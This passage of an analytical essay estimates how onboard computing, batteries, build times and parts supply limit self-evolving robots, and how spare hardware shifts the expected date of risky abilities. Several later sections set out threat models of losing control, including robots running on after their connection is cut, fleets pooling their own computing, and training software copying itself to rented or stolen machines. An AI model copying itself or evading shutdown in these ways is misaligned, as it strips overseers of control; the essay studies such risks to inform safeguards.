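Some recent projects have moved on to harder tasks. *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) reports that most research on designing bodies and controllers together still concerns movement, and that systematic work on handling objects is only beginning. In 2026, Guo and colleagues evolved robot hands for five such tasks, each of which needed far more practice than a few seconds of walking. Their 70-generation trial covered at most 2,240 hands, fewer than a tenth as many designs as one of Sims's runs. Harder tasks need more computing per test, which offsets much of the gain from faster chips.

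Soft robots have advanced less. *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls progress on them limited, with controllers that often just repeat a simple rhythm and tasks that typically involve only basic locomotion. Researchers often use EvoGym, a shared test program in which robots are flat grids of soft, rigid and muscle-like squares. Even a five-by-five grid allows more than 10<sup>17</sup> bodies. A computer that tested a million of them every second would need over 3,000 years to try them all, so no realistic increase in speed would let a blind search cover every body.

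A project that can't test everything has to choose which robot bodies get computing time. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) describes a program that adjusts how long the controllers train in each generation. The program extends training in stages and uses the learning curves so far to estimate how promising each body is. It stops when the estimate for the bodies that would survive comes close enough to the population average. The tests involve carrying an object, pushing one and crossing a bridge. Like the method of Cheney and colleagues, this one is meant to avoid rejecting a good body because its controller hasn't had time to adapt to it, but it is also meant to avoid fully training every bad one.

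### Language models as designers

Suggesting better designs also wastes fewer tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for coding programs, and RoboBuilder, for robots, both use an AI model's suggestions instead of random changes.

A suggestion from a language model takes much more computing than a random mutation, but it can still be cheap compared with a test. Take a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers that writes 1,000 tokens, or word fragments, to describe a new design. At two operations per number for each token, this takes about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP. Training one of Guo and colleagues' hands on one task involves about 66 million simulated steps, and each step needs around a million FLOP just for the controller's decisions, which makes 6.6 × 10<sup>13</sup>. The suggestion costs as much as the decisions of about three hands. Simulating the physics and updating the controller would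 add considerably to the cost of each hand, so the model would pay for itself if it avoided a few hopeless designs. (A model that deliberates at length before it answers might write a hundred times as much, and would have to save correspondingly more.)

This gain depends on the model knowing something useful about the problem. Language models learn from large amounts of human-written code, which probably helps more with fixing software than with inventing an unfamiliar robot body. Even so, a language model can make consistent changes to several lines of code at once, so it can get from one working program to another in cases like Yampolskiy's examples, where blind mutation failed.

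People still set the scoring rules in these systems. A better automated designer would not have prevented Taylor and Massey's one-push swimmers if the rules had still rewarded them, and it might even have found the trick sooner.

### Simulated and physical practice

All the large increases in practice described here took place in simulation. A large fleet of real robots could gather as much experience if the body stays the same. A thousand identical robots working around the clock would accumulate 44 years of practice, as much as the ten million simulated robots had between them, in about 16 days. The amount of physical experience available for training a controller depends mainly on how many robots people build and keep running. A faster processor could help the controller learn more from each recording, but it couldn't make the robots act faster.

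Evolving bodies requires trying many different ones, which a fleet of a thousand identical machines can't supply, however long it runs. The universal controller's year and a half of practice consisted of four seconds with each of 11.5 million different bodies. Building that many bodies at one an hour would take about 1,300 years.

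## How much computing a robot can carry

Nearly all the computing in those experiments happened in laboratories and data centres, most of it before any robot moved. A robot at work has only its onboard processor and whatever computers it can reach by radio. The onboard processor shares a battery with the motors, heats the robot's enclosed body, and has to finish each calculation before the robot's surroundings change.

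### What the battery allows

Figure, a US company that makes humanoid robots, has published enough about its latest battery to estimate how much running a processor shortens the robot's working time. According to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*, the battery holds 2.3 kilowatt-hours and runs the robot for five hours at peak performance, so the whole robot draws about 460 watts on average.

Jetson Thor, a leading computer for robots, draws up to 130 watts. At that rate, it would empty Figure's battery in 17.7 hours with every motor off. A computer that drew ten times as much would empty it in less than two hours. For a working robot, we assume that 130 of the 460 watts go to the processor and the other 330 to everything else. The 450-watt row in the table corresponds to a powerful desktop graphics card.

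| Power drawn by the processor | Battery life, processor alone | Battery life, robot working |
|---|---|---|
| 130 W | 17.7 hours | 5 hours |
| 450 W | 5.1 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 1,300 W | 1.8 hours | 1.4 hours |

A bigger battery would let the robot work longer, but it would add weight. To work for five hours with the 1,300-watt processor, the robot would need about 8.2 kilowatt-hours. Assuming a battery pack stores a round figure of 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the extra capacity would weigh about 29 kilograms, and the motors would use more power to carry it.

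A powerful processor shortens battery life more on small robots, because their motors use less power. *EagleVLA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared processors on three robots with a 500-watt-hour battery. With a 450-watt desktop card, the battery lasted as little as a sixth as long as with Jetson Orin, Thor's predecessor, which draws at most 50 watts. This implies that the rest of that robot used only about 30 watts.

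Almost all the electricity a processor draws turns into heat. At 130 watts, this heat seems manageable. In tests for *LoopQ* (2026), Thor ran in its highest power mode with the fan at maximum, and the chip stayed at or below 56 °C without slowing down. A chip enclosed in a torso with motors and a battery would presumably run hotter. At 1,300 watts, the robot would have to get rid of as much heat as a small fan heater produces.

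### Headline speeds

Thor went on sale in August 2025, according to *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025). NVIDIA advertises 2,070 trillion operations a second for the T5000, the faster of Thor's two versions. That figure depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. A chip can multiply 4-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, but a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number.

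The advertised speed is for 4-bit numbers and a "sparse" network, in which half the numbers are zero in a regular pattern, so the chip can skip those multiplications. Without skipping, the speed halves to 1,035 trillion. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists 517 trillion for 8-bit numbers and 258 trillion for 16-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers the speed is 8.1 trillion, close to the round figure of 10<sup>13</sup> used earlier to compare Thor with insect brains.

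| Processor | Speed, in trillions of operations a second | Memory | Memory read per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor T5000 | 2,070 (4-bit, sparse); 258 (16-bit) | 128 GB | 273 GB | 40–130 W |
| Jetson Thor T4000 | 1,200 (4-bit, sparse) | 64 GB | 273 GB | 40–70 W |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395 | 59 (16-bit) | 128 GB | 256 GB | 45–120 W |

Advertised speeds can exaggerate the gap between robot chips. Qualcomm's *IQ10 Series* advertises 700 trillion operations a second for a processor that Qualcomm (2026) launched in January for humanoids and other robots. Thor's advertised speed is three times that. The Qualcomm chip performs 350 trillion 8-bit operations a second without skipping zeros, and on that basis Thor is only about one and a half times as fast. NVIDIA also offers a larger, faster robot computer, the IGX T7000, which reaches 5,581 trillion 4-bit operations a second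 when skipping zeros, but only with a separate workstation graphics card.

Comparisons between generations have the same problem. NVIDIA says Thor has more than 7.5 times the computing power of Orin, but that figure compares Thor's 4-bit speed with Orin's 8-bit speed. When Yang and colleagues ran the same robot-control model on both, each calculation took 1.4 seconds on Orin and 0.45 seconds on Thor, so Thor was about three times as fast.

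Memory speed limits the gain from Orin to Thor, because a processor has to read a model's adjustable numbers from memory before using them, and Thor reads only a third more data per second than Orin. A model with 7 billion numbers of 16 bits each fills 14 gigabytes. Thor reads 273 gigabytes a second, so it takes 0.05 seconds to read the model once, however fast its arithmetic is.

Robot computers use memory that draws less power but is slower. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) compares Thor with the B100, a data-centre chip that reads 8,000 gigabytes a second from memory. The B100 does 16-bit arithmetic about seven times as fast as Thor but reads memory 29 times as fast. Doubling Thor's arithmetic speed without speeding up its memory might therefore help very little.

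The amount of computer memory also limits how much of the recent past a robot can use. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a control model that kept camera images from 1,000 past moments available would take about 0.8 seconds to make each decision on Thor. With images from 10,000 moments, which cover less than 17 minutes at ten moments a second, the model would need 137 gigabytes of memory, more than Thor has.

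### A slow model and a fast one

A correct movement can fail if it comes too late. *CT-VAM* (2026), a small control model that runs on a Jetson Orin NX, controlled a robot that had to pour balls from a container. If the calculation takes too long, the robot acts on an old camera image, corrects its aim late and pours less steadily.

Many current robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Xu and colleagues ran 18 of these models on Thor, including one in two versions. They used an image from a simulated test of household tasks in which the robot makes 20 small movements a second. One calculation took between 0.077 and 6.3 seconds, and only 10 of the 19 versions could keep up with the robot's movements.

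Model size explained only 9 per cent of the variation in speed on Thor. The slowest model writes its movements as digits, one after another. It needs 208 pieces of text, and each requires its own pass through the model. Faster models produce a whole batch of movements in a few passes.

Most of the models plan between 5 and 50 movements at once, so the robot can carry out one batch while the processor works on the next. Fifty movements last two and a half seconds. If somebody moves a cup during that time, the robot may keep reaching for where it used to be.

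Figure's *Helix* divides the work of controlling a humanoid robot between two models, each running entirely inside the robot on its own low-power graphics processor. The larger model has 7 billion parameters. It interprets the scene and any spoken or written command 7 to 9 times a second, and reduces the result to a short list of numbers. The smaller model has 80 million parameters and combines that list with the latest camera image to control the head, torso, arms and fingers 200 times a second.

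A later version adds a third layer for balance. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, this layer has 10 million adjustable numbers and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. At two operations per number, the layer needs about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, less than a ten-thousandth of Thor's 16-bit speed. Figure says a robot with this system unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions without human help.

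Drones have even less room for hardware. *LiteVLA-H* (2026), a model for drones that runs on a Jetson AGX Orin, can produce a flight command in 0.05 seconds. Describing the scene in two or three sentences takes about three times as long. The drone would steer too slowly if it had to wait for a description before every command, so the model describes the scene less often, in the background.

Balance and quick movement therefore take little onboard computing. Most of the computing goes to interpreting what the robot sees, and a robot could do harm with very little interpretation. On this evidence, limited onboard computing does much more to protect people from robots that must understand complicated situations than from agile robots that understand little.

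Better software can also make models run faster on the same chip. Xu and colleagues made the model π<sub>0.5</sub> 7.2 times faster on Thor by compiling its program, switching to specialised software and using numbers with fewer bits. Its predecessor, π<sub>0</sub>, may have similar room for improvement. Jiang and colleagues calculated that Thor could run π<sub>0</sub> in 0.053 seconds with ideal software, while Yang and colleagues measured 0.448 seconds with ordinary software.

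Faster software does not necessarily make a robot's battery last longer. In *LoopQ*'s tests, using shorter numbers never reduced the total energy Thor used over ten simulated tasks, although that total included the energy used to run the simulation.

### Acting and evolving

Running a controller doesn't change it. In their September 2026 survey of self-evolving humanoids, Nguyen and colleagues count a change as self-evolution only if it lasts and comes from the robot's own experience, including feedback from people. The robot must also have some way of starting the process itself, for example by exploring or by reviewing its failures.

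A robot that used records of its falls to train a better walking controller, and then kept that controller, would count as self-evolving. Nguyen and colleagues call self-evolution passive when only outside data and control trigger it, as when engineers decide to retrain the robot.

They distinguish a fast loop from a slow one. In the fast loop, which lasts milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts and its programs stay fixed. In the slow loop, which takes hours to months, the robot uses its experience to update itself. The update can change how it moves, what it recognises, what it remembers, how it plans, or its record of its own body, including changes such as a worn joint or a replaced hand.

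Each cycle of the slow loop involves proposing a change, simulating it, checking the result and storing what worked. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet worked out how to run this full loop on a robot for years within the robot's limits on time, energy, heat and memory. The slow loop can wait, which helps, but it is harder to find spare computing for it while the robot still has to see, plan and keep its balance.

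Guo and colleagues used about 4.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train the networks behind the genotype of their robot hands, as described earlier. At its full 16-bit speed, Thor would take almost 21 days to do the same amount of arithmetic and would use 64 kilowatt-hours, or 28 charges of Figure's battery. It would take longer in practice because no chip sustains its top speed.

That rules out doing the job during a working day, but a robot plugged into the wall doesn't depend on its battery, and could finish in about two months by training for eight hours a night. The updates that Nguyen and colleagues describe probably need much less computing, because researchers increasingly store what a robot learns in small add-on modules and leave the main network unchanged. The onboard limit slows self-evolution but doesn't prevent it.

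### Computing outside the robot

A robot with a good network connection can avoid most of the limit on how much computing it can carry. Jiang and colleagues calculated how long different computers would take to turn a camera image into movements using π<sub>0</sub>, a model with 2.7 billion adjustable numbers, including the time to send data both ways.

| Where the model runs | Connection | Delay in seconds |
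|---|---|---|
| On the robot (Thor) | None | 0.053 |
| Nearby B100 | WiFi 7 | 0.008 |
| Nearby B100 | 5G | 0.028 |
| Nearby B100 | 4G | 0.073 |
| B100 in a distant data centre | 4G | 0.273 |

These predicted speeds are best cases. When Jiang and colleagues checked their method against a carefully tuned program on a desktop card, the program reached 73 to 83 per cent of the predicted speed. The remote chip is still faster than the onboard one unless the connection is poor. It can also run much larger models. By the same method, a B100 could make almost ten decisions a second with a model of 81 billion parameters, while Thor would make about two a second with a model one-fifth the size.

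Jiang and colleagues found that interpreting the scene on a server and controlling the joints on the robot usually takes longer than doing everything on board, because the server has to send a large amount of intermediate data. Over 5G, that transfer alone takes about a quarter of a second. A design like Helix might avoid the problem, since its large model passes on only a short list of numbers.

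The slow loop suits remote computers even better, because a delay of a second doesn't matter to a process that takes hours. In fleet learning, robots send recordings to a data centre, which trains a new controller and sends it back to all of them. If each of 1,000 robots falls once a day, the data centre receives 1,000 examples a day, and every robot can benefit from the other robots' falls. A fault in the new controller would also reach all 1,000 robots.

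Some evidence suggests that companies already do this. Sacra's *Figure's Helix Threatens Model Layer*, an investment-research summary, reports that Figure updates its working robots wirelessly and improves their control with data from homes and a BMW deployment. Figure itself reports that it trained its balance controller in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once and then used it across its fleet.

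So the small processor inside a robot is a weak safeguard by itself, but it makes the robot depend on a network and on computers that somebody owns. If a server controls each movement, the server's owner can stop the robot by shutting the server down, provided the robot is designed to stop safely when it loses its connection. As long as the owner can and will do this, the robot doesn't meet the definition of serious risk.

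### When cutting the connection fails

Robots that use remote computers only for learning can keep working without them. If the connection were cut, a humanoid running Helix would get no further updates, but it would keep using its current program until its battery ran out, or longer if it could reach a charger.

People would therefore have to spot a bad update before it reached the robots, and the transfer would be quick. At the 5G speed that Jiang and colleagues assume, a robot could download Helix's small model in under three seconds and its large one in under four minutes.

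Nguyen and colleagues want people to keep the power to pause a robot's evolution and return it to an earlier, safe version. This is sensible, but if the command travels over the same network, cutting the connection also prevents people from restoring that version. The robot would need to store the safe version on board, with a switch that its own updates can't alter.

The owner may also be unwilling to cut the connection. A warehouse operator that relies on robots loses money for every hour they stand still, so it may wait for proof that something is wrong. An army or criminal group that wants the robots to cause harm has no reason to cut the connection, and it may also own the computers.

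Remote control is least practical in some of the places where Eiben and colleagues expect people to send evolving robots, especially other planets. Even from the Moon, a signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach Earth and return. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimates that Thor would need at least 0.34 seconds per decision to control a docking rover, compared with 0.11 seconds for a 575-watt desktop card. Thor would still respond sooner than any computer on Earth because of the signal delay. The robots that most need onboard computing will therefore often be those that people are least able to reach and switch off.

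A large enough fleet could also supply its own computing. A thousand robots with Thor processors could together do 16-bit arithmetic about as fast as 150 B100 chips. If the work divided perfectly, they could do as much arithmetic in half an hour as Guo and colleagues' training job required.

Ordinary training wouldn't divide that well among robots linked by radio, because the processors have to exchange large amounts of data. Evolution would divide better, because each robot could simulate different candidates and share only their genetic descriptions and scores. One of Guo and colleagues' genotypes has just 32 numbers. Figure designed its first production line to build up to 12,000 humanoids a year, so fleets of this size are plausible before the end of 2031. Somebody would still have to install the evolution software, unless a system could do so itself.

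Cutting off one data centre also achieves little if the training can move to another. Air and colleagues tested a system that copied itself to a second computer, and a fleet's training software might in principle copy itself to rented or stolen machines. The robots' owners could still withhold electricity and spare parts, which the fleet could not obtain over a network.

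## How long it takes to build and test robot bodies

Evolving robot bodies requires new ones in every generation, whereas a fleet that only retrains its controllers can keep the bodies it has. If people or machines have to build each new body, construction may limit robot evolution more than computing does. A few laboratories have published their robots' build times, so this can be checked.

### Ten minutes per robot

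The "mother robot" that Brodbeck and colleagues built in 2015 was an ordinary industrial arm with a gripper and a supply of hot glue. It assembled robots from two kinds of cube. The plastic cubes were six centimetres wide, and each held a battery, a small processor, a radio and a motor that turned one face. The wooden cubes were half as wide and had no moving parts. Each gene was an instruction for adding one cube: how to turn the structure built so far, which cube to pick up, where to glue it and, if it had a motor, how far and in what rhythm its moving face should swing. The arm carried each finished robot to a test area, where it crawled for four or eight seconds under a camera.

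Five experiments each had ten generations of ten robots, or 500 robots in all. The speeds in the table are averages for the best three robots in a generation.

| Experiment | First generation (cm/s) | Last generation (cm/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard floor | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.8 times |
| Carpet | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 times |
| Carpet, motor settings fixed | 3.1 | 6.2 | 2.0 times |
| Soft foam | 2.8 | 6.7 | 2.4 times |
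| Soft foam, starting from earlier successes | 5.0 | 7.2 | 1.4 times |

According to the University of Cambridge's *On the origin of (robot) species*, a mother robot took about ten minutes to design, build and test each child robot. At that rate, 500 robots take about 83 hours. Nearly all of that time goes on picking up, turning and gluing cubes, so a faster computer would have saved almost none of it.

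The University of Cambridge also describes the process as free of human intervention, which isn't quite right. People took every robot apart afterwards and removed the glue, and in the last experiment somebody steadied half-built robots that would otherwise have fallen over. That bit of help seems to have mattered. The arm could hold only 550 grams, which limited a robot to three motorised cubes, and in the first four experiments a single type of body took over the population. With a person steadying the robots, the population stayed more varied and was still producing new successful designs in the tenth generation. (That experiment also used different mutation rates, so the steadying may not be the whole explanation.)

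Physical tests are noisy as well as slow. In *Mother Robots Build Children Robots to Experiment With Artificial Evolution*, the researchers told Ackerman that robots with identical genomes sometimes behaved quite differently, so the best robot in one generation could do badly in the next. Testing each robot several times would reduce the noise but take longer.

Iida said the children were too simple to become mothers themselves. A child could swing the faces of its cubes back and forth, but it lacked the gripper, camera and tank of glue at 165 °C that the mother used. The mother's arm was a commercial product made in a factory.

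### Building fewer bodies

Two years later, the same mother robot found a good design in far fewer attempts. Rosendo, von Atzigen and Iida (2017), in *The trade-off between morphology and control in the co-optimized design of robots*, replaced evolution with Bayesian optimisation, the method Yu and colleagues later used to choose among arrangements of legs. Each robot had two motorised cubes. The program chose the second cube's orientation, how far to shift it (in half-centimetre steps) and three motor settings, which gave 101,871 possible robots. Building each design took 15 minutes, and testing it 50 times took another 30. The best of the 50 designs was the 25th, which the mother robot reached in less than 19 hours.

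Rosendo and colleagues contrast this with the 500 robots of 2015, though they acknowledge that they made no formal comparison. The contrast overstates the new method's advantage, because the 500 came from five separate experiments of 100 each and those robots could have up to five cubes. Still, 25 is very few robots, and the reduction came from a better statistical method, not a bigger computer.

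They also tried to save building time by settling on a body early and then tuning only its controller, as engineers usually do. When they stopped building after 20 or 40 per cent of the available time, tuning improved the robot but never made it as good as the robots from the full search, so new controllers, though quick to try, can't always make up for a poor body. Shifting one cube by half a centimetre made more difference than the last adjustments to the motors.

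Another way to save time is to build one robot that can change its own shape. *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (Nygaard, Martin and colleagues, 2018) describes a four-legged robot with small motors that lengthened or shortened two segments of each leg. An evolutionary algorithm set ten numbers for each candidate, two for the leg segments and eight for the gait, and scored it on speed and steadiness. An experiment had three runs of eight generations with eight candidates each, or 192 tests. Each test took at most about a minute, including the change of leg length, so an experiment needed little more than three hours of testing. But a person had to step in every one to five minutes because the robot had fallen over or come too close to the edge of the test area.

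The experiment ran at two supply voltages. The lower voltage cut the motors' speed and strength by about 20 per cent, as a fading battery might. Robots that evolved at the lower voltage tended to have shorter legs, which work like a lower gear on a bicycle. They did about as well as the full-voltage robots at low and moderate speeds, but their top speed was about 6 metres a minute instead of 9.

So a physical body can adapt to its circumstances in an afternoon if no one has to build a new body. But evolution can change only the parts that the designers motorised. This robot can lengthen its shins, but it can't add a fifth leg or lose its heavy frame.

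### The Autonomous Robot Evolution project

Researchers in York, Edinburgh, Bristol and Amsterdam wanted a much wider range of bodies. In their Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a 3D printer made a plastic "skeleton" to an evolved design, and a robot arm added ready-made "organs" from a stock. The main organ was the head, which held the battery and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The others were wheels, joints, sensors and unpowered castors. While the skeleton was still stuck to the printer, the arm pressed the head into it, then pulled the skeleton off using the head as a handle. The arm then clipped on the other organs and plugged their cables into the head.

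Getting the arm to do all this took years. In February 2019, people still moved the skeleton from the printer to the assembly area and attached the wheels by hand (Winfield, 2019). By 2023, according to *Practical hardware for evolvable robots*, the equipment could turn a digital design into a working robot without human help. In a New Scientist article quoted by ZME Science, Emma Hart, a member of the project, said this took about four hours per robot, depending on how complicated the skeleton was.

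A newly built robot then has to learn to use its body, because the controller it inherited may not suit that body. Eiben therefore argues in *Real-World Robot Evolution* that every robot needs an "infancy", in which it practises with different controllers and is not yet allowed to reproduce. His rough calculation assumes that a robot takes 12 hours to make, and that a new controller takes ten seconds to install and a minute to test. Making and testing 1,000 new bodies would then take about 501 days, while testing 1,000 new controllers in one body would take less than a day. He concludes that as much of the improvement as possible should come from learning.

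The project achieved automatic construction, but its robots showed few useful adaptations. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* openly presents the equipment as a source of lessons rather than a successful system to copy. The head's base covered much of the printer's plate, leaving a margin only about 7.5 centimetres wide in which body shapes could evolve. Printing started from a flat surface, so every robot had a flat underside, although the underside is where unusual shapes would help most on rough ground. Most of the evolved robots were flat rings with a few organs around the edge. One of the few exceptions had a wedge-shaped body that nudged it around obstacles it couldn't sense.

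Electrical power ruled out many other designs. A current loses voltage as it passes through a cable, and the loss in volts is the current in amperes multiplied by the cable's resistance in ohms. The project's cables had a resistance of about 1 ohm each, and the electronics in a joint stopped working if the loss exceeded about 2 volts. In a leg with two joints, the first cable carries the current for both and the second carries only the outer joint's:

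total loss = (inner current + outer current) × 1 + outer current × 1

When both joints draw their full 1.25 amperes, the wiring loses 3.75 volts and the outer joint fails. If the inner joint draws 1 ampere and the outer one 0.5, the loss is exactly 2 volts and the leg works, but the outer joint is weak. Legs with three joints were not feasible, although all of these legs walk in a simulation that ignores wiring.

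The equipment's designers would do some of this differently now, starting with the battery, and those changes would shift many of the limits. But any factory can make only certain bodies. In a 2024 editorial, *Autonomous (re)production, learning and bio-inspired robotics workshop*, the project's leaders (Tyrrell, Hart and colleagues) say only that new robots can be produced automatically "in some circumstances".

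### Five thousand robots

Suppose a laboratory evolves robots over 50 generations of 100 and builds every one. At four hours per robot, a single production line takes 20,000 hours, or about 2.3 years, to build all 5,000. With 100 lines, each generation takes four hours and the whole run takes 200 hours, or just over eight days. A computer a thousand times faster would change neither figure. The table shows the same run for three build times, excluding learning time.

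| Time per robot | One production line | 100 production lines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (the mother robot) | 35 days | 8 hours |
| 4 hours (Hart's figure) | 2.3 years | 8 days |
| 12 hours (Eiben's assumption) | 6.8 years | 25 days |

These figures support the claim that building limits the pace, but they also show that spending more money can speed it up a lot. A large company could afford a hundred printers and robot arms, and could use them to finish many runs of this size before the end of 2031.

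Physical production could not match the simulations. Strgar and colleagues tested ten million simulated robots in 1,000 generations. Building that many at four hours each would take about 46 years on 100 production lines. With 10,000 lines, one for each robot in a generation, it would still take more than five months, because each generation has to wait for the one before. Adding more lines would not shorten that, but faster printing would.

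If every robot has to try 1,000 controllers at 70 seconds each, it spends more than 19 hours learning, and the eight-day run on 100 production lines grows to about seven weeks. Most of that time goes to practice rather than construction. A simulator can replace some of the practice, so computing power might still matter to a laboratory with plenty of production lines.

### How much simulation can save

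The main reply to the claim about building is that nobody has to build every candidate. Matthews and colleagues note that evolving robots directly in hardware has taken hundreds of physical trials, whereas their laptop program did all its design work in simulation. Iida suggested that the mother robot's successors could use simulation to choose the most promising candidates and physical tests to decide among those.

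In the example with 5,000 robots, suppose a simulator scores all 100 candidates in each generation and the laboratory builds only the best five. The laboratory then needs 250 physical robots, which one line can make in six weeks instead of 2.3 years. If it builds five robots only in every tenth generation, it needs 25, which takes about four days. A faster computer then becomes useful, because it can test more candidates between builds or simulate each one in finer detail.

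Even very simple calculations can save a lot of building. Before the mother robot started on a design, a program checked that the arm could build it, it would stay upright, it had a motor and its parts wouldn't collide. When Brodbeck and colleagues mutated working designs with three cubes, about 55 per cent of the results failed this check. The arm would otherwise have spent much of its time building robots that fell over or couldn't move. With the check in place, about 96 per cent of builds succeeded.

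Limiting evolution to robots that can be built can make better designs harder to find, as the Autonomous Robot Evolution project found. Its program first discarded every design that the equipment couldn't make, which removed so many that a few family lines took over the population. A good robot might have been only two mutations away, but evolution couldn't reach it if the robot in between was impossible to build. The researchers then tried repairing faulty designs instead of discarding them. This kept more variety, but a small genetic change could now have either no effect on the repaired body or a very large one, which made gradual improvement harder.

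The reality gap mostly determines how many builds a laboratory can skip, and the measurements so far don't show it closing steadily as computers improve. Two of Lipson and Pollack's three robots managed less than 40 per cent of their simulated performance in 2000, and so did Guo and colleagues' better rotating hand in 2026, on a much harder task. In between, Strgar and colleagues' spring robot did better in reality than in simulation. There are too few robots, and their tasks differ too much, to draw a trend from these numbers.

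The experiment by Nygaard and colleagues suggests why the size of the gap varies so much. They retested robots that had evolved at full voltage, this time with motors about 20 per cent weaker. The slowest robot hardly changed, but the fastest dropped from 9.0 metres a minute to 5.6, apparently because it began to stumble and miss steps. A simulator that overestimated motor strength by a similar amount would therefore predict the slow robot's speed well but greatly overestimate the fast one's. Some methods deal with the gap by steering the search towards designs that the simulator predicts well, but Nygaard and colleagues warn that this may favour simple movements. If so, simulation avoids more physical building for slow, steady robots than for agile ones, which would presumably be harder to stop.

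Some simulators give up accuracy for speed, so more computing power can narrow part of the gap between simulation and reality, but correcting the remaining errors still requires tests of real robots. In *Real-World Robot Evolution*, Eiben proposes running a physical and a simulated population side by side as a single species. Both use the same genetic format, so a physical robot and a simulated one can have offspring together. The simulated population supplies new designs quickly, and tests of the physical one show where the simulator is wrong.

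The field seems to be heading toward a middle position, where physical building limits the pace when bodies are hard to simulate and computing limits it when they are easy to simulate. But faster design would not let robots reproduce on their own, because even with a perfect simulator they would depend on people for most of their parts.

### Why robots don't yet make robots

The printed skeleton was the easy part of the robots in the Autonomous Robot Evolution project. The project bought all the parts that made them move or sense. Modern processors come from specialised factories that rely on a long chain of suppliers. No robot, and no group of robots working without people, makes its own processors, motors or batteries from raw materials, whereas an animal makes all of its equivalents from food.

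Robots can assemble ready-made modules. The self-copying robot of 2005 did this with cubes that people supplied. *EMERGE Modular Robot* describes a more recent kit designed to make evolved bodies quick to build, and says that transferring evolved bodies into reality is still "in its infancy". The kit's modules join with magnets, which makes assembly fast but means that a strong enough movement can pull the robot apart.

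In 2025, Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University demonstrated what they called robot metabolism, in which robots can grow by adding parts and can replace a broken part with one from another machine. Their modules are bars with magnets at the ends that can lengthen, shorten and crawl. Separate bars joined into flat shapes and then into a pyramid-like robot, which picked up one more bar, used it as a walking stick and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. But the bars are factory-made, with motors, battery and electronics inside, and the robots can't make new ones.

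Even the newest projects, such as RoboBuilder and Guo and colleagues' evolved hands, still involve people in construction. In 2026, researchers have progressed much faster in designing robots than in getting robots to build other robots.

### Processors as parts

Apart from their speed, processors also limit self-evolving robots because every robot needs at least one. Each motorised cube in the robots that the mother robot built had its own small processor, and each robot in the Autonomous Robot Evolution project had one in its head and more in its organs.

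Imagine a robot that can assemble a copy of itself in four hours from a storeroom of parts, with each copy able to do the same. Their number doubles every four hours. If the storeroom holds 10,000 sets of parts with one processor in each, it will be empty within 56 hours. After that, the population can grow only as fast as deliveries arrive. With 500 processors a day, there can be at most 500 new robots a day, however many robots are waiting to build them. Replacing each chip with one ten times faster would make the robots more capable but wouldn't add a single robot. (One fast chip could control several bodies by radio, but each body would still need some electronics to receive the commands and drive its motors.)

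Controlling the supply of processors, as Eiben and colleagues suggest, would guard against some robots much better than others. A robot that has to understand a complicated scene needs something like a Jetson Thor, which only one company makes and which is fairly easy to track. The robots that the mother robot built ran on hobbyist circuit boards, and similar chips go into toys and washing machines in enormous numbers. Nobody could realistically ration those chips, so for simple robots the scarcer parts would probably be motors and batteries.

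Robots that could take parts from other machines would be able to keep building for a while if their supply were interrupted. Wyder and colleagues' robots already absorb modules from one another, but this doesn't increase the total number of modules. Taking motors and chips from cars or household appliances would add new parts, but a robot would have to recognise them, remove them undamaged and fit them to a body they weren't made for, which is far harder than joining magnetic bars.

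## How far spare hardware moves the estimated date

Faster computers do nothing for a shortage of motors. A shortage of computing is different, because the supply grows every year at a rate that researchers track. That makes it possible to estimate how long the shortage would last and how much sooner spare hardware would end it. Suppose a dangerous ability needs R factors of ten more computing than anyone has now, and the supply grows by g factors of ten a year:

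wait in years = R ÷ g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Fivefold is about 0.7 orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase takes 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4 years. The growth rate is fairly well measured. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range is fourfold to sixfold a year, at which a tenfold increase takes 1.3 to 1.7 years.

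Spare hardware shortens the wait at the same rate. Someone who thinks robots need a thousand times more computing than exists would expect to wait 4.3 years for it. If it turned out that data centres already had a thousandfold surplus, there would be no wait. A larger surplus would make no further difference, because the wait can't be shorter than zero.

### A huge gap and a small one

According to the published estimates discussed earlier, repeating biological evolution would take roughly 12 to 25 factors of ten more computing than the largest known training run. If available computing grows fivefold a year, reaching that level would take 17 to 36 years. If better methods also cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, the combined gain is fifteenfold a year, or 1.18 factors of ten, and the wait falls to between 10 and 21 years.

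Neither range is a forecast, because fivefold growth can't last that long. Each year, according to Epoch AI, training costs grow 3.5-fold and a dollar spent on chips buys 49 per cent more performance. Together, these give about fivefold growth, mostly from higher spending. Seventeen more years of that spending growth would make a training run about two billion times as expensive. Engineers would also probably not need to repeat evolution.

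For a task that needs only ten times today's computing, the formula gives 1.4 years, or 0.85 years if methods also improve threefold each year. These figures apply only to a project that already uses the world's largest computers, so they aren't forecasts either. Guo and colleagues used only eight chips, and could have made their 16-hour training job ten times longer and finished in less than a week.

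The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's language model Grok 4, used about a million times as much computing as that job. Anyone who can pay could therefore already give a robot project of this size a million times more computing, an increase equal to more than eight years of growth. An estimated date that assumed such projects had to wait for bigger computers would be too late by up to eight and a half years. That date marks only when enough computing is available, and the project may still lack a method that makes good use of it.

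### How long fivefold growth can last

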